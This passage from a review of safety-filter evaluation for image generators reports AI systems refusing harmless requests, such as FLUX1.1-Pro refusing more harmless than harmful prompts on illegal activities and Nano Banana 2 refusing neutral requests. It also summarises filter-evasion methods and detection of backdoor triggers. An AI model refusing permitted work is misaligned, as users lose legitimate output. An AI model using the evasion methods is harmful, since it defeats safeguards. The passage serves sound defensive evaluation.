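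VALOR's tests have no dedicated set of visual synonyms. A language model might not flag spilled red paint and leave the prompt unchanged, or it might rewrite the prompt but keep the same appearance. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini let through at least half of the prompts that described things by appearance or spread the meaning over harmless words, though few of those led to harmful pictures. The larger GPT-4o flagged more prompts, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones in the main test, or 29% when it had examples to follow.

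### Checking the finished picture as well

Checking the finished picture can catch any successful rewording, because the forbidden content has to appear there. Jin and colleagues tested seven image checkers on human-labelled pictures from ten generators, 6,000 of them harmless and 5,439 unsafe.

| Image checker | Unsafe pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
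| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Llava Guard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o was far more accurate on pictures than on prompts, where it blocked many harmless requests. The other checkers missed about half or more of the unsafe pictures, so adding just any image filter would give limited protection. The commercial services may have scored low partly because their policies don't cover every subject in the benchmark.

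If a prompt check misses half of the rewordings that would produce an unsafe picture, and GPT-4o then misses 13.6% of the pictures, about 7% of those rewordings get past both checks. With Multihead Detector, the figure is about 23%. These estimates assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is more plausible for a prompt check and a picture check than for two prompt checks. The estimates don't apply to repeated attempts, because if the picture check doesn't recognise a certain kind of unsafe picture, every wording that passes the prompt check and produces that picture will get through.

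## What the published scores mean in use

Detector papers often test about as many attacks as harmless prompts. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of the prompts a real service receives, so a detector's precision in use can be much lower than the published figure.

### When attacks are rare

Take T2IShield's covariance test, for which Wang and colleagues reported a precision of 80.2% and a recall of 95.0% on VillanDiffusion. If half the prompts were harmless, then

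false positive rate = 0.950 × (1 − 0.802) / 0.802 ≈ 23%

Now suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger. On average, the test catches 0.95 triggered prompts and flags about 234 of the 999 harmless ones. That is 247 false alarms for every real one, and a precision of 0.4%. The general formula is

precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*]

where π is the share of prompts that are attacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate. The table applies it to detectors that all have a recall of 95%.

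| False positive rate | Precision if half the prompts are attacks | One in 100 | One in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (T2IShield on VillanDiffusion) | 80% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 95% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% | 49% |

Li and colleagues compared CSTI, their early-denoising detector, with its rivals at a false positive rate limit of 5%. CSTI's average AUC was 98.0%, but at this limit, if one request in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 54 would be real. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with artificial data containing one attack per 100 harmless cases. The curve used to calculate AUC looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many practical uses.

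A detector for rare attacks therefore needs a very low false positive rate, and researchers need many harmless prompts to measure one. Qi and colleagues report that SafeGuider flagged 0.15% of about 2,000 MS-COCO captions, which is only three captions. It flagged 0.70% of captions from Conceptual Captions, which supplied its harmless training examples. If recall were 95% and one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be 39% at the first rate and 12% at the second.

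A slower second check can remove many false alarms. T2IShield's trigger search had an F1 score of 86% on equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, but Wang and colleagues don't give its false positive rate. Suppose the search confirms 86% of real triggers and wrongly confirms 14% of harmless prompts, which would produce that F1 score. If one prompt in 1,000 had a trigger, false alarms would fall from 234 to 33, and precision would rise from 0.4% to 2.4%. If the first check had a 5% false positive rate instead, the search would raise precision from 1.9% to about 10%.

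Searching the 235 flagged prompts at 39 seconds each would take about two and a half hours, compared with nearly four hours to generate all 1,000 pictures. With the 5% detector, the searches would take about half an hour.

These calculations assume that the second check is no less accurate on prompts the first check misclassified than on other prompts. That may be optimistic, because both checks could misclassify a prompt that describes a single object, such as "a picture of a puppy".

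### Thresholds chosen on similar data

A detector looks better than it is if researchers choose its threshold using the test prompts. Arp and colleagues recommend tuning on a separate set. They also warn that a threshold chosen on test data may perform very differently on real traffic, which is more varied.

Li and colleagues compared seven detectors, setting each threshold on the same 300 harmless prompts used for the evaluation. That allows a fair comparison but doesn't predict an operator's false positive rate. Even if new prompts came from the same source, a threshold that flags 15 of 300 could easily have a true rate anywhere from 3% to 8%. CSTI's single-step versions, for instance, went well over their false positive limit when Li and colleagues set the thresholds on separate prompts.

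Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used the test prompts when they chose T2IShield's settings.

Averages can also hide large differences between triggers. For the covariance test on VillanDiffusion, precision ranged from 73.5% for the trigger "anonymous" to 89.8% for "kitty". If half the prompts in each test were harmless, the false positive rates were about 30% and 11%. The average may be a poor guide for someone who downloads a tampered model, because they need to know how well the test works on that model's trigger.

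### Labels from the prompt or the picture

A test can label a case unsafe because of what the prompt requests or because of what the picture shows. The choice can completely change a detector's score. *InGuard* reports that only 3% of I2P's pornographic prompts produced pornography on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, a recent generator. Imagine two detectors tested on 100 of these prompts, three of which produce pornographic pictures:

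| Detector | Recall, prompt labels | Recall, picture labels | Precision, picture labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all 100 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Flags only the three | 3% | 100% | 100% |

Prompt labels suit an operator who wants to refuse every attempt. Li and colleagues count failed attacks as unsafe, partly because even a failed attack may spoil the picture. Picture labels suit an operator who only wants to keep unsafe pictures from appearing, but they depend on the random seed, so a test should use several seeds per prompt.

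Cheng and colleagues point out that a picture that violates someone's privacy or expresses discrimination may look harmless without its prompt. They therefore showed both the picture and the prompt to the three AI models that judged their results.

### Why attack success is not the opposite of recall

Recall alone doesn't determine the attack success rate. If there is no other filter,

attack success rate = share of prompts that pass × share of those that produce the intended picture

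How often a prompt produces an unsafe picture depends heavily on the generator. *InGuard* reports that MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced pornographic pictures 1.2% of the time on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B and 25.5% of the time on HunyuanImage-2.1. If a detector missed half of these prompts at random, its recall would be 50% on both generators, but the attack success rate would be 0.6% on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B and about 13% on HunyuanImage-2.1.

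Jin and colleagues use a stricter definition of success, in which the prompt has to pass the prompt check and produce a harmful picture, and the picture has to pass the image check and match the original request. They tested DACA, an attack that spreads the meaning of a prompt over harmless descriptions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of DACA's prompts got past both checks, but only 8% also led to pictures that people judged harmful. GPT-4o rated 30% of DACA's pictures as matching the original request.

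### Attacks that also appeared in training

A detector may do well on a familiar attack because it has learned that attack's quirks. Arp and colleagues give the example of a network monitor trained on data in which most attacks come from one region. The monitor may learn to recognise the region's internet addresses instead of the attacks. SafeGuider may likewise have learned to recognise a style of writing.

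Detectors can also perform worse on new material. SafeGuider missed sexual prompts from I2P at more than twice the rate it missed those from META, one of its training collections. T2IShield's covariance test lost far more recall when the attack itself was new.

Near-copies of training prompts can also end up in the test set. *InGuard*'s developers wrote prompts from real images, in both English and Chinese, and rewrote some to include cartoon characters. They kept all the prompts based on one image in the same set, then removed near-duplicates across the two sets. Without these precautions, the classifier could have trained on the English version of a Chinese test prompt.

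But separating prompts this way doesn't make the attacks new to the detector. To test a detector on an unfamiliar type of attack, researchers have to leave that whole type out of training and tuning.

### Attackers who know the detector

Tests on fixed collections of attack prompts can't measure how well a detector works against someone trying to evade it specifically. DisDet, for example, failed only when its developers optimised a trigger to evade it. Wang and colleagues' original T2IShield paper doesn't include such a test.

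Qi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about SafeGuider and the image generator. Because SafeGuider reads the marker at the end of the prompt, they first tried inserting up to nine extra end markers in different places. This didn't help the attacker. They then optimised prompts to minimise

loss = (1 − δ) × generator loss + δ × detector loss

The generator loss is low when the prompt is likely to produce the unsafe picture, and the detector loss is low when the prompt is likely to pass the detector. The weight δ sets how much the attack prioritizes evasion. The attack did best at δ = 0.5, where 1.84% of the prompts succeeded. Without SafeGuider, 87% of the original prompts succeeded. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 218 prompts, in which case 1.84% would be four prompts.

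This is much better evidence than a test on old attacks, but it covers only the methods Qi and colleagues tried. SafeGuider later did much worse against visual synonyms for nudity.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists "inappropriate threat models" among the ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues identified, and adds that tests against adaptive attackers must be carefully constructed to be meaningful. A convincing test of an image-prompt detector would include natural rewordings as well as optimised strings. Its write-up would also state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can see the detector's scores or only its refusals.

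### Harmless prompts that look unsafe

Cheng and colleagues also had a language model write harmful versions of OVERT's risky-sounding but harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of five image services and models refused.

| System | All harmless prompts | Harmless, sexual content | Harmless, violence | All harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 68.0 | 32.5 | 48.6 |
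| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5 | 34.0 | 15.0 | 57.2 |
| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 76.3 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro, strictest setting | 35.9 | 62.0 | 86.5 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image checker | 2.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Systems that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. But the two versions of DALL-E 3 show that a system can refuse more harmless prompts without providing much more protection. Through the programming interface, DALL-E 3 refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones.

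On illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused more of the harmless prompts (72.5%) than the harmful ones (58.4%). In one pair, it refused a video game scene about planning drug smuggling but accepted a realistic version of the scene.

As with the other OVERT results, these rates are higher than ordinary users would see. Some refusals may also have been justified, since the AI judges rated 5% to 11% of the results from the "harmless" prompts as harmful.

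More recent services also differ widely. In a test of social bias, *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of all requests and 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3% of all requests. Many of the prompts may have contained stereotypes, so 21.2% isn't a false refusal rate. But Nano Banana 2 repeatedly refused some neutral requests, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people.

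Evidence on medical and art-historical prompts is limited. SafeGuider's harmless examples include a medical training exercise about gunshot wounds, but Qi and colleagues don't report separate error rates for such prompts, and neither do Cheng and colleagues. The closest figure comes from the CALM developers, whose simple classifier flagged 27% of harmless terms on sensitive subjects.

A low refusal rate can also hide mistakes if the system rewrites prompts instead of refusing them. Qi and colleagues report that SafeGuider produced a picture for 100% of harmless prompts but altered the few it wrongly flagged. Cheng and colleagues rewrote OVERT prompts to avoid unnecessary refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut Imagen 3's refusals from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

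### What to ask of a new detector

At a minimum, a paper on a new detector should answer these questions:

- How many harmless prompts did the researchers test, and how many did the detector flag? Even with no false alarms in 3,000 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. The prompts should come from real users and include a separate group that only looks unsafe.
- Did the researchers fix the threshold before the test, using different prompts?
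- Does "unsafe" describe the prompt or the picture? For attacks on a content filter, the paper should report both how many prompts passed and how many of those produced the forbidden picture.
- How did the detector do on a type of attack that played no part in its training or tuning?
- What happened when someone who knew how the detector worked tried to get past it, and how many attempts did they have?
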